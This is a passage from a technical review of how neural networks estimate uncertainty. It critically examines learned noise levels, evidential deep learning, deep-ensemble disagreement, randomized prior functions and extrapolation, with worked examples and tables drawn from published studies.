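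Fitting a straight line to the parabola with one learned noise level gives a noise variance of 0.01 + 0.089 = 0.099, which is the true noise variance plus the line's mean squared error. The learned standard deviation is therefore 0.31 instead of 0.1. For the regularised curve, the learned standard deviation is 0.18, even though the curve's hypothesis class contains the truth. The total predictive variance is about right on average in both cases, which is enough for someone who only wants intervals for new outcomes. But the usual split of that variance counts the model's error as irreducible noise, which misleads someone deciding whether to collect more data or improve the model.

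The derivation assumes that the prediction does not depend on the outcomes used to estimate the noise. A network that fits its training outcomes too closely leaves residuals that are too small and can learn a noise level below the true one.

Learning the noise can also make the predicted mean less accurate. Suppose a model predicts one constant everywhere but fits a separate noise level at each input. Where the constant fits badly, the noise level rises, which reduces the influence of those inputs on the mean. For the parabola, the fitted constant falls from 0.33 to about 0.15, and the mean squared error increases by more than a third. Zhang and colleagues note that two earlier groups had observed such losses of accuracy in practice.

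One remedy is to multiply each example's loss by a power of its predicted noise variance, as Chen and colleagues do in their wind power forecasts. At full strength, this returns the constant to 0.33. But as Jiménez and colleagues point out, the weighting changes how the network learns the mean and does not change the formula for the learned noise.

Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the noise in each outcome and require these estimates to average zero. With a single noise level and a large sample, this removes the square of the average error from the estimated noise variance but leaves in the variance of the error across inputs. The straight line's errors already average zero, so its noise estimate would remain 0.31.

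### The position paper's experiments

To test these ideas, Jiménez and colleagues used outcomes of the form

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise},$$

with a noise standard deviation of $x^2$. Between 0 and 0.4 the sine completes more than seven cycles while the noise is low, and beyond 0.4 it changes slowly while the noise grows. They trained an ensemble of ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units, on samples of 50, 100 and 500 points.

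On the left, the ensemble failed to follow the oscillations. It greatly overestimated the noise, which was actually close to zero, and its members differed little. With more data, the ensemble became more confident but still overestimated the noise there.

The paper attributes the missed oscillations to regularisation. The sample is probably just as important, because the inputs are concentrated on the right. Only about 3 points in 100 fall below 0.1, where the sine completes about six cycles, so a network with no regularisation would also have trouble fitting the oscillations. The experiment demonstrates absorption well but does not isolate its cause.

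To measure how much the networks' predictions varied, the researchers built a reference distribution of the predictions that the same training procedure would give across new samples and new random starts. They approximated it by drawing 20 datasets and training ten networks on each, which requires access to the process that produced the data. The reference distribution also leaves out bias, because it describes only variation around the average trained model. A method could therefore match it perfectly and still be overconfident.

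The table compares this reference with eight methods, with results averaged over test inputs. The bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random 60% of the data, and the Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained set of weights.

| Method | Variance, 100 points | Its square root | Average deviation from the truth, 100 points | Variance, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.20 | 0.084 | 0.013 |
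| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.147 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.190 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.194 | 0.008 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.269 | 0.013 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.28 | 0.127 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 1.46 | 0.179 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 2.05 | 0.133 | 0.487 |

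With 100 data points, the deep ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance. Its members were trained on the same dataset, so their disagreement reflected only the variance from the training procedure. Five methods gave variances below the reference, and for the same five, the average deviation from the truth was larger than the square root of the variance.

The paper states that all the methods gave variances below the reference, but its table contradicts this. Variational inference gave about twice the reference variance, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about 50 times and the Laplace approximation about 100 times. The researchers explain the high Bayesian values as a failure to learn the function from so few points. They also drew only 200 samples in the Monte Carlo runs and discarded the first 50, so the result may be weak evidence about the exact posterior.

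They repeated the comparison on New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. They divided the 1.2 million training trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to approximate the reference distribution. The reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave a variance of 0.0083. Its variance was below the reference for most test trips, about 80% according to the text, though a figure caption implies 70%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again exceeded the reference, at 0.115. The Gaussian process, which had fallen below the reference on the synthetic data, also exceeded it here, at 0.064.

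The taxi data give weaker evidence of absorption. Nobody knows the true noise in trip durations, so the researchers used the noise that five networks had learned from the full training set as a reference. That reference may itself contain absorbed bias. The ensemble's average noise variance was very close to it (0.1222 compared with 0.1218), and the bootstrap ensemble's was too low. The discrepancy was larger for trips where the model's bias was high, so absorption may be serious for some inputs without being visible in the average.

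### Networks that learn their own spread

Evidential networks are designed to estimate uncertainty without training or sampling many models. A single network outputs a distribution over possible predictions, and the user reads the epistemic uncertainty from its width. For a yes-or-no outcome, the distribution is usually a Beta over the probability of "yes", with two parameters that act like counts of positive and negative observations. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) extended the idea to numerical outcomes and claimed to learn both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty without sampling.

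The training data contain no examples of the distribution over probabilities that the network has to learn. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the true probability at an input is one fixed number, so there is no true distribution over probabilities to sample from. The network receives only outcomes, so the loss has to be lowest when the distribution it reports has the right width.

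Many evidential methods train a network to minimise the average loss of a probability drawn at random from the distribution it reports. For convex losses such as logarithmic loss, this average is never lower than the loss of the distribution's mean. The loss is therefore lowest when the network puts all the probability mass on a single value. After seven heads in ten tosses, it would report a probability of exactly 0.7 with complete certainty.

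Designers prevent this by adding a penalty $\lambda$ times the divergence of the reported distribution from a uniform one. For a coin that landed heads in a fraction $\hat p$ of the tosses, logarithmic loss then has the exact solution

$$\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(1+\frac{\hat p}{\lambda},\;1+\frac{1-\hat p}{\lambda}\right).$$

This is the posterior a Bayesian would hold after $1/\lambda$ tosses, regardless of how many there actually were. The actual number drops out because the loss applies the penalty once per example, so the total penalty grows with the data.

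| Standard deviation of the probability of heads | 7 heads in 10 tosses | 700 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, $\lambda=1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Evidential, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Evidential, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Bayesian posterior | 0.13 | 0.014 |

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove the general version. They show that several published losses with different justifications are equivalent, and that each trains the network towards a target that does not depend on the sample size. Setting $\lambda=1/n$ would fix the coin example. But with many different inputs, the amount of relevant data varies between them, and a single $\lambda$ cannot reflect that.

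In a simulation, Bengs and colleagues measured the entropy of the reported distribution, which could range from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (a uniform distribution). For the same 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy was 0 with no penalty, 4.87 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 8.19 with $\lambda=10$, so the reported confidence depended heavily on the strength of the penalty.

However, for every $\lambda$ of 0.1 or more, the entropy fell steadily as the number of tosses grew, which should not happen with their loss. The figures are consistent with a penalty applied once to the whole sample, so the simulation shows the influence of $\lambda$ but not the insensitivity to sample size that the theory predicts.

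*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) introduced the reference distribution that the position paper later extended to random starts. It describes the penalty as an uncertainty budget, because minimising the penalised loss is equivalent to fixing the total spread over the training points at a level that $\lambda$ determines. Its theorem shows only that the reported distribution differs from the reference for some $\lambda$ and some input, so it does not rule out a good choice of $\lambda$. The experiments make one look unlikely, at least for the problem studied.

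The outcome in those experiments was binary, with a probability that varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9, and all the training data lay in the left half of the input range. Jürgens and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on 100 fresh samples to obtain the reference, then compared it with evidential networks for six values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5. The evidential networks' distributions stayed relatively far from the reference at every value, both in the half with training data and in the half without.

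Some evidential methods compute the loss on the averaged prediction, so the loss doesn't determine how wide the distribution should be. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) both predict heads with probability 0.5, so they have the same loss, although one is uniform and the other is narrow. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such networks 40 times on the same data, changing only the initial weights, the parameters of the predicted distributions varied widely between runs. Adding a penalty reduced this variation, but the width then depended on the penalty.

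For numerical outcomes, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, conclude that the method is a heuristic. The position paper's results support this conclusion. As the sample grew from 100 to 500 points, the spread of evidential regression rose from 0.003 to 0.013, while the reference variance fell from 0.041 to the same value. A user who saw only the evidential estimates would have thought that more data had increased the model's ignorance. With 100 points, the method's noise estimate was also much lower than those of the other methods, so bias in the mean does not always lead to an overestimate of the noise.

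Evidential networks have nevertheless done well at detecting inputs unlike the training data. For that task, a network only has to give unfamiliar inputs a larger spread than familiar ones, which it can do even if every spread is the wrong size. Shen and colleagues conclude that the methods work for this task even though they measure uncertainty poorly.

### Spread as a lower bound

Jiménez and colleagues advise users in safety-critical settings to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, to assess bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, and to combine several methods. By the decomposition, an estimate is a lower bound if the reported spread is no larger than the real variance, because squared bias can only add to the variance. The averages in both experiments meet this condition for the deep ensemble, the bootstrap ensemble and dropout.

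Some other methods give uncertainties much larger than their errors. With 100 synthetic points, the Laplace approximation gave a standard deviation of about 2, while its predictions were off by 0.13 on average. An evidential network with $\lambda=1$ still gives an uncertainty of 0.25 after 1,000 coin tosses, when the typical error is below 0.02. An exact posterior can also be too wide, as in the earlier example of a fixed truth at the centre of the prior.

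Even for a deep ensemble, the bound applies to the expected error of a single member. Averaging the members removes most of the procedural variance from the prediction but leaves it in the reported spread. If bias and data uncertainty are small, the averaged prediction can be much more accurate than the spread suggests. The advice is a reasonable default for ensembles that share a dataset, but it does not hold for epistemic estimates in general, and users who apply it to other methods may reject good predictions.

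Checking for bias with held-out data also takes care, because comparing the mean squared error with the learned noise variance can miss it. For the straight line, both are 0.099. The signed residuals are more informative. Between $x=0.9$ and $x=1$ they are nearly all positive and average 0.57, whereas pure noise would average close to zero. This check needs enough outcomes in a region where the error keeps the same sign. At the left end of the synthetic function, the sign changes several times over a stretch with only a few points, so the residuals there would look much like noise.

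## What disagreement between trained networks measures

The members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so they can disagree only because of their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. How much these differences affect the trained networks depends on what the data leave undetermined.

### Directions that training never changes

A large network often has more weights than training examples, and many settings of the weights then fit the data exactly. They all have the same training loss, but gradient descent ends at a particular one. Researchers call this implicit regularisation because it narrows the choice of model as an explicit penalty would.

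A linear model $f_w(x)=x^{\top}w$ with $d$ weights and $n<d$ noiseless observations shows where the preference comes from. Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs, none of them a combination of the others, and let $y=Xw^*$ be the outcomes. The gradient of the squared error $\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|^2$ is $X^{\top}(Xw-y)$, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Gradient descent therefore never moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to all the training inputs. If $P$ is the projection onto those perpendicular directions, training from starting weights $w_0$ ends at

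$$w_\infty=Pw_0+X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y .$$

The first term is the part of the starting point that training does not change. The second is the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Any other exact fit differs from $w_\infty$ by a vector perpendicular to $w_\infty - w_0$, so it is farther from $w_0$. Gradient descent therefore converges to the exact fit nearest its starting point.

Young uses this result to find an ensemble's spread. Suppose each member draws its starting weights independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$. The term with $y$ is the same for every member, so the variance of their predictions at a query $x$ is

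$$\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\big]=\alpha^2\,\|Px\|^2 .$$

This is the initialisation variance times the squared length of the part of the query that the data do not constrain.

If a model has two weights and its training inputs all lie along the first axis, each ensemble member's prediction at $(0,1)$ is its own starting value for the second weight. When the true second weight is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the predictions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the ensemble's error is about 1. With $\alpha=10$, the standard deviation would be 10, and the average of a large ensemble would still be off by about 1.

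A Bayesian with a Gaussian prior of variance $\tau^2$ on each weight would have a posterior variance of $\tau^2\|Px\|^2$. The ensemble's variance, $\alpha^2\|Px\|^2$, is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, and engineers choose $\alpha$ to make training work, not to express a belief. Young tested this by training ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights, on 20 observations, varying $\alpha$ by a factor of about 300. The measured variances had a median relative error of 1.9% against the ensemble formula, and they matched the posterior variance only where $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$.

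Young's claim that disagreement follows the training procedure is slightly too strong in the linear case. The factor $\|Px\|^2$ is the same in both formulas, so the ensemble ranks queries exactly as the posterior does, and only the scale is arbitrary. That ranking may still differ from the ranking by error. If the example had a third weight with a true value of 0, a query at $(0,0,1)$ would have the same spread of 0.1 as one at $(0,1,0)$, but the average prediction at $(0,0,1)$ would be almost exactly right.

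Any amount of weight decay removes even this spread if training runs long enough, because it pulls the unconstrained part of $w$ to zero in every member and all members reach the same solution. In the example, the ensemble's standard deviation would then be 0, but its prediction would still be wrong by 1.

Networks are not linear in their weights, but very wide ones behave almost as if they were, because each weight needs to move only slightly during training. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, show that such a network gives the same predictions as a kernel regression shifted by the network's initial function $s_0$. Without a penalty, the prediction is

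$$f(x)=s_0(x)+k_x^{\top}K^{-1}\big(y-s_0(X)\big),$$

where $s_0(X)$ lists the initial predictions at the training inputs. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by how similarly the network's outputs at them respond to small changes in the weights. Training corrects the initial function at the observed inputs and, through the kernel, near them. Elsewhere the initial function remains. In this limit the order of the data and the length of training no longer matter, so $s_0$ is the only source of disagreement. Huang, Lam and Zhang treat the resulting variation as a nuisance and look for ways to eliminate it, whereas users of deep ensembles read the same variation as a measure of ignorance.

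### How predictions would change with more width

Members can also disagree because their hidden units compute different features. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study this in random-feature models. These are networks with one hidden layer whose units keep their random initial values, so that training changes only the output weights $\theta_i$:

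$$h(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i,x).$$

Here $\phi(\omega_i,x)$ is the output of the $i$-th hidden unit, whose random weights are $\omega_i$. Each member has its own random features, which outnumber the training examples. The output weights start at zero, so gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and the random starting weights of Young's model have no effect.

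Their main theorem is that, under mild conditions on the features, the average prediction of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide model at every input. Variance is the expected squared distance from the average, so in these models it equals the expected squared difference between the predictions of a finite model and the infinitely wide one. An ensemble's variance at $x$ therefore measures how much a network's prediction there would change if the network were much wider. It does not measure how far the infinitely wide model is from the true function.

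The variance regains a Bayesian meaning if the features are Gaussian, which means that each feature's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance $k$. It then equals

$$v(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|^2}{D-n-1},$$

where $v(x)$ is the posterior variance of a noiseless Gaussian process with kernel $k$, and $\|h_\infty\|$ is the norm of the infinitely wide model's function in the space that belongs to the kernel. The ensemble then ranks inputs as the Gaussian process does. But the fraction depends on the width $D$, so the size of the variance has no fixed relation to the posterior variance.

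In the earlier example, a bump function is observed once at 0. With a length scale of 1, the infinitely wide model predicts 1.61 at 0.5, where the true value is 2.65, and the Gaussian process reports a standard deviation of 0.47.

| Gaussian features per member | Standard deviation between members | Error of the members' average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.086 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 1.04 |

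The expected average and its error are the same at every width, while the spread falls by a factor of eleven. A Gaussian process whose scale is set by maximum likelihood instead multiplies $v(x)$ by $\|h_\infty\|^2/n$. The two variances are equal only if $D=2n+1$, which would be three features here.

Unlike a Gaussian feature, whose value at the query is partly independent of its values at the training inputs, a real ReLU unit can be fully determined by those values when the inputs have few dimensions, because they can fix its weights. In an experiment with six observations and 200 ReLU features per model, the ensemble variance and the Gaussian process variance differed substantially across the range of inputs, so even the ranking of inputs by variance was no longer reliable. The equivalence between averaging many models and widening one was more robust. With a small ridge penalty, the gap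 between an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to the penalty. In tests on California house prices, ensembles of ordinary neural networks also performed about as well as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters.

The theory was meant to explain measurements on image classifiers from *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single, wider network of about equal accuracy. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each reduced squared error relative to one ResNet-18. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.76 on a newer set of similar images. By the ensemble identity, averaging reduces the members' average squared error by exactly their spread, so the members tended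 to disagree on the images where a wider network would do better. Some of the correlation arises because both reductions are measured from the error of the same small network. However, Abe and colleagues found the reductions about as similar as those of two ensembles with matching performance, so the wider network improved predictions much as another ensemble would have.

Abe and colleagues also asked whether disagreement carries information that a single network lacks. Ensembles disagreed more on images from a different source than on ordinary test images, but single networks were also less confident on these shifted images. They therefore compared images on which the ensemble members had the same average uncertainty, measured by $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, and found that the expected variance was nearly identical for familiar and shifted images. The differences were a few percentage points at most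 or statistically insignificant, across ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. An exact Bayesian model, by contrast, had higher variance on shifted inputs after the same adjustment. Disagreement can still help find shifted images, since it rises on them, but in these tests it added almost no information beyond the confidence of the individual networks.

A follow-up study, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), directly varied disagreement in nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. Encouraging members to disagree during training improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging disagreement often did not harm the ensembles of large networks. One reason may be that large networks are right and confident on most images, so a member can differ from the others only by predicting worse. The second result is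 more troubling for a user who reads spread as ignorance, because an engineer can lower the reported uncertainty of an ensemble of large networks without improving its predictions.

### Spread that disappears

In some settings, training removes the disagreement completely even though the correct epistemic value stays high. Young proves this for predictors trained across many tasks. Such a network takes a whole dataset and a query as input, and learns from many different datasets to predict the outcome at the query. Prior-fitted networks work this way, learning from synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior.

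The Bayesian predictive distribution given the dataset is the only predictor that minimizes logarithmic loss averaged over all the tasks. If the network can represent that predictor and training reaches it, every member of the ensemble converges to it, whatever its random seed, so any continuous measure of disagreement goes to zero. The mutual-information term does not change, because it depends only on the prior and the data.

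Young tested this on the earlier problem with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, in which the training data don't determine which probability applies at the query. The correct mutual-information term is 0.368 nats. Ensembles of eight small networks gave an estimate of 0.231 early in training and 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training. The early estimate was closer only because the networks' random starting weights still made them disagree. The fully trained networks had the right predictive entropy, but the decomposition counted almost all of it as chance.

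The theorem does not cover an ordinary deep ensemble trained on a single dataset. Such an ensemble has no examples of other tasks from which to learn to hedge at the query. Its loss therefore does not determine its prediction there, and the initialisation formula is the better guide. Young suggests that practical ensembles, with limited training and early stopping, fall between the two cases.

Spread can also shrink as ordinary networks get larger. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied the size of Bayesian neural networks and of their training sets. They found that epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large models and sometimes also when there was little training data. One would expect it to rise in both cases, since more functions fit the data when the model is larger, and less data should leave the model more uncertain. The collapse undermines the use of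 epistemic uncertainty for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports the same effect in a broader range of models. Suppose an engineer trains 100 networks, divides them into ten groups of ten, and treats the average of each group as one member of an ensemble. If the networks vary independently, the variance between groups is a tenth of the variance between networks. The overall average and its error stay the same, but the reported uncertainty is much lower. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network acts like one of these groups because it averages over many smaller networks inside it. Kirsch also tests a way of extracting these smaller networks from a trained model to recover some of the lost disagreement.

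The hypothesis fits the random-feature theory, in which a wider model approaches the average of many narrower ones. But width alone does not guarantee collapse, because disagreement also depends on how the networks are initialized. In the random-feature models, the output weights start at zero, so disagreement comes only from the choice of features and averages out as the width grows. In a wide network that starts from a random function of fixed size, the disagreement persists. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and noiseless observations at $-1$ and 1, the tangent-kernel formula gives a standard deviation of 0.26 at the origin in the limit of infinite width. If the output weights start at zero instead, the limit is 0.

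### A shared preference for simple features

Random starting weights make members differ, but implicit regularisation pushes them towards similar functions. A linear model shows how this shared bias can hide a serious error. Suppose every training input has the form $(3s,s)$ and the true function is three times the second feature. Any weights with $3w_1+w_2=3$ fit the data. The shortest such vector is $(0.9,0.3)$, so nine tenths of each training prediction comes from the first feature, only because its values are larger. With $\alpha=0.1$, all members start close to zero and end close to this solution.

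At the query $(0,1)$, where the features don't follow the relationship they have in the training data, the members predict about 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.095. The true value is 3, so the error is 28 times the standard deviation. The members agree because they share an inductive bias toward the larger feature, which the training data neither support nor contradict.

Networks can prefer simple features equally strongly. Harshay Shah and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) by joining pairs of images so that a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, appeared above a photograph of a car or a truck. In the training data, 0 always came with a car and 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied on the digit alone. When the researchers shuffled the digits at test time, accuracy dropped to chance, although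 the photographs still determined the label. Ensembles could fail in the same way, because each member had learned to use the digit. The members of such an ensemble will tend to label a 0 above a truck as a car, and their agreement will not reveal that the photograph contradicts that label.

This preference for simple features may also help explain why networks trained from different seeds make similar mistakes on ordinary photographs. Jiang, Baek and Kolter's account concerns how common features are rather than how simple, but the effect on an ensemble is similar because its members are most likely to share the features that are easiest to learn.

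Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, trained about 46,000 neural operators, networks used in scientific computing to map one function to another. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained networks to map polynomials $u$ to $0.5\,u'+2u^2$ and varied the number of points at which the networks saw the output functions. For most architectures, denser points reduced both the errors and their variation between training runs, but for DeepONets, a standard architecture, the variation was about the same at every density. Yen and colleagues think this is likely because DeepONets quickly settle on solutions that are too smooth, whatever the density. Consistency between runs in this case reflects an assumption built into the architecture.

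### Adding randomness that training preserves

If an ensemble's spread comes from its starting weights, one remedy is to choose the distribution of those weights deliberately and keep training from erasing its effect. Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer proposed such a method in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each member is the sum of two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained so that the sum fits the data. Training makes the members agree where there are data, but the fixed networks tend to keep their predictions different elsewhere.

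For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this method produces exact posterior samples. Recall the learner that estimates a single number with prior $N(0,1)$ from four observations with noise variance 1. To create a member, draw $w_0$ from the prior, add fresh noise $\varepsilon_i$ of variance 1 to each observation $y_i$, and find the $w$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}(y_i+\varepsilon_i-w)^2+(w-w_0)^2 .$$

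The solution is $w=\big(w_0+\sum_i(y_i+\varepsilon_i)\big)/5$. Over many members, its mean is 0.8 times the average observation and its variance is $(1+4)/25=0.2$, exactly as in the posterior. Matching the posterior variance requires both kinds of randomness, since the variance would be 0.04 without the fresh noise and 0.16 without the random $w_0$.

The penalty $(w-w_0)^2$ pulls each ensemble member towards its own starting point, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them all towards zero. In the example with two weights, it would preserve the spread along the second axis, so starting weights with a standard deviation of 1 would give an ensemble standard deviation of 1, about the size of the error. But the user has to know that 1 is a reasonable scale. The method turns an ensemble into a sample from a chosen posterior, so it also reproduces any mismatch between the prior and the true function.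 The guarantee covers only linear models, so for ordinary networks the method is an approximation.

Bobby He, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Yee Whye Teh extended the idea to very wide networks in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020). A wide trained network would be an exact posterior sample if its initial function were drawn from the Gaussian process whose kernel is the tangent kernel. An ordinary initial function varies too little. In the ReLU network with one hidden layer, its variance is half the required value at every input. They therefore add to each ensemble member an untrained random function that supplies the missing covariance. They prove that, in the wide limit, the corrected ensemble is never less uncertain than a standard one, and they report that it can perform better on unfamiliar inputs.

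With observations at $-1$ and 1, the correction raises the standard deviation at the origin from 0.26 to 0.54. Exact inference in the wide network with a Gaussian prior on its weights also gave 0.26, so the correction has replaced that prior with one that allows more variation. The increase does not mean that 0.26 was too low, because the true function determines which value is closer to the actual error.

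### The case for ordinary ensembles

Jain and Bates defend the usual method on different grounds. They start from the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new datasets by giving the training examples random weights and refitting the model each time. Under the assumptions of their large-sample result, they prove that the ratio of the mutual-information term calculated from these refits to the Bayesian term tends to 1. One part of the bootstrap estimate comes from reweighting the data and the other from changing the random seed while the weights on the data stay fixed, and a deep ensemble estimates only the seed part.

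They measured both parts on four classification tasks. The table's size columns compare quantities by the slope of a line through the origin, fitted over the test inputs.

| Task | Reweighting part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
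| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger in every task, and the deep ensemble reproduced it fairly well. Based on the slopes, the ensemble recovers very roughly 54% to 78% of the whole bootstrap estimate. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an estimator that is correct in large samples.

The link between the theorem and the measurements is weak. The theorem assumes that the data identify the parameters and that training finds the maximum-likelihood estimate. Under these assumptions, the seed would make no difference in large samples, and the entire estimate would come from reweighting the data. In the experiments, the variation came mainly from the seed, which deep ensembles capture but the theorem does not justify using. In the noiseless example with two weights, reweighting the training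 points changes nothing, and the disagreement at $(0,1)$ comes entirely from the seed. The variance of that disagreement is $\alpha^2$, which an engineer can set to any value. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiable parameters are doubtful assumptions for deep networks. Their results do show that ensembles over seeds contain most of the variation that a user would find by repeating the whole procedure on reweighted data.

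The neural-operator experiments give similar evidence and show its limits. For the polynomial task, Yen and colleagues trained 750 networks, one for each combination of 15 sets of starting weights and 50 training sets of 250 functions. Starting weights usually explained more of the variation in a network's overall error than the choice of training set did, at least when the output points were evenly spaced. They also tested whether the 15 networks trained on a single dataset could represent all 750. With 75 or more output points, the 80th percentile of the 15 networks' errors was usually within 10% of the value for all 750.

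The same ensembles were much less reliable for individual test functions. Their estimates often missed the correct 80% level by more than 10%, and the size of the miss depended on the training dataset. Yen and colleagues calculated all these error levels from the true answers, which a user would not have. An ensemble over starting weights can thus misestimate the range of errors at a particular input even when the correct output is known, because a different training set would have shifted all its members together.

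Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, identifies a case in which an ensemble does have the right distribution. The networks are ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior on the weights, and they can represent the true function. If the network has exactly as many hidden units as it needs, unlimited data leave only the order of those units undetermined. The posterior then divides its probability equally among all reorderings of one set of weights. A deep ensemble has a distribution of the same shape, since training brings each member to one of those orderings.

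Extra hidden units leave the weights more freedom, because several units can together compute what one unit computes. For example, two units with input and output weights of 0.71 can replace a single unit whose weights are both 1. Each contributes half of the original output, and the sum of the squared weights stays the same, so both versions fit the data equally well and have the same prior density. The posterior therefore covers a continuous range of possible shares between the units, however much data is added. In experiments with data from a five-unit network and models of up to 40 units, the sampled weights closely followed the predicted distribution of shares.

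All these weight settings compute the same function, so the variance of the predictions still goes to zero. Rügamer argues that the remaining variation in the weights should also count as epistemic uncertainty. This variation matters for methods that work directly with the weights, such as continual learning methods that try to protect the weights earlier tasks depend on. It is irrelevant to someone who wants to know how far a prediction is from the true function. Rügamer's result vindicates deep ensembles in the case it covers, where the members agree because they have all learned the true function. The harder cases are those with limited data, where the members still disagree, and those where they agree on the wrong function.

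## Queries outside the training data and the choice of new data

Far enough from the training data, the observations carry no information about the function, so the learner's inductive bias determines both the prediction and the spread around it. The parabola $x^2$ again serves as an example, with 100 observations between $-1$ and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. Three learners predict the value at $x=6$, where the true value is 36. One fits straight lines, one fits quadratic curves, and one uses a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 1.

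| | Average prediction at 6 | Posterior standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.33 | 0.10 | 36 |
| Gaussian process | 0.0 | 1.0 | 36 |
| Quadratic curves | 36 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The Gaussian process and the quadratic learner both fit the observations well and have almost the same uncertainty at 6, but the error of one is 30 times as large as that of the other. The Gaussian process returns to its prior there, and its standard deviation would stay at 1.0 even after a million more observations from the same interval.

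Neural networks tend to extend smooth functions to inputs outside the training data. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, studied this in flow-matching models, which generate a possible outcome by moving random noise along a learned path that depends on the input. Given an invalid input, these models still produce plausible outcomes with low variance. The researchers then tested whether the variance between three such models could reveal invalid inputs. In one task, valid inputs lay on a spiral and invalid ones off it. In the other, the inputs were temperature maps, with artificial hot spots in cold regions of the invalid maps.

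A random invalid input had a higher variance than a random valid one 69% of the time on the spiral and 86% of the time on the maps, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold calibrated on valid inputs still accepted 89% of the invalid spiral inputs. The ensemble had only three models, and the test measured detection rather than the size of the error. But when the researchers trained a single model to behave differently on artificially generated invalid inputs, it ranked the pairs correctly at least 99% of the time in both tasks. The networks could therefore learn to distinguish valid from invalid inputs, but ordinary training does not require them to.

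### Ignorance that more of the same data cannot remove

Young describes a problem in which the learner can identify exactly what information it lacks, but no amount of ordinary training data supplies it. Inputs are either 0 or 1, and a fair coin toss has set a hidden bit $J$. Every training example has input 0, and its label is another fair coin toss, unrelated to $J$. The learner must predict the label at input 1, which equals $J$.

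Both values of $J$ remain equally probable no matter how many training examples arrive, so the mutual-information term at input 1 stays at $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. The average entropy is zero because $J$ determines the label there. A single observation at input 1 reveals $J$ and removes all the uncertainty.

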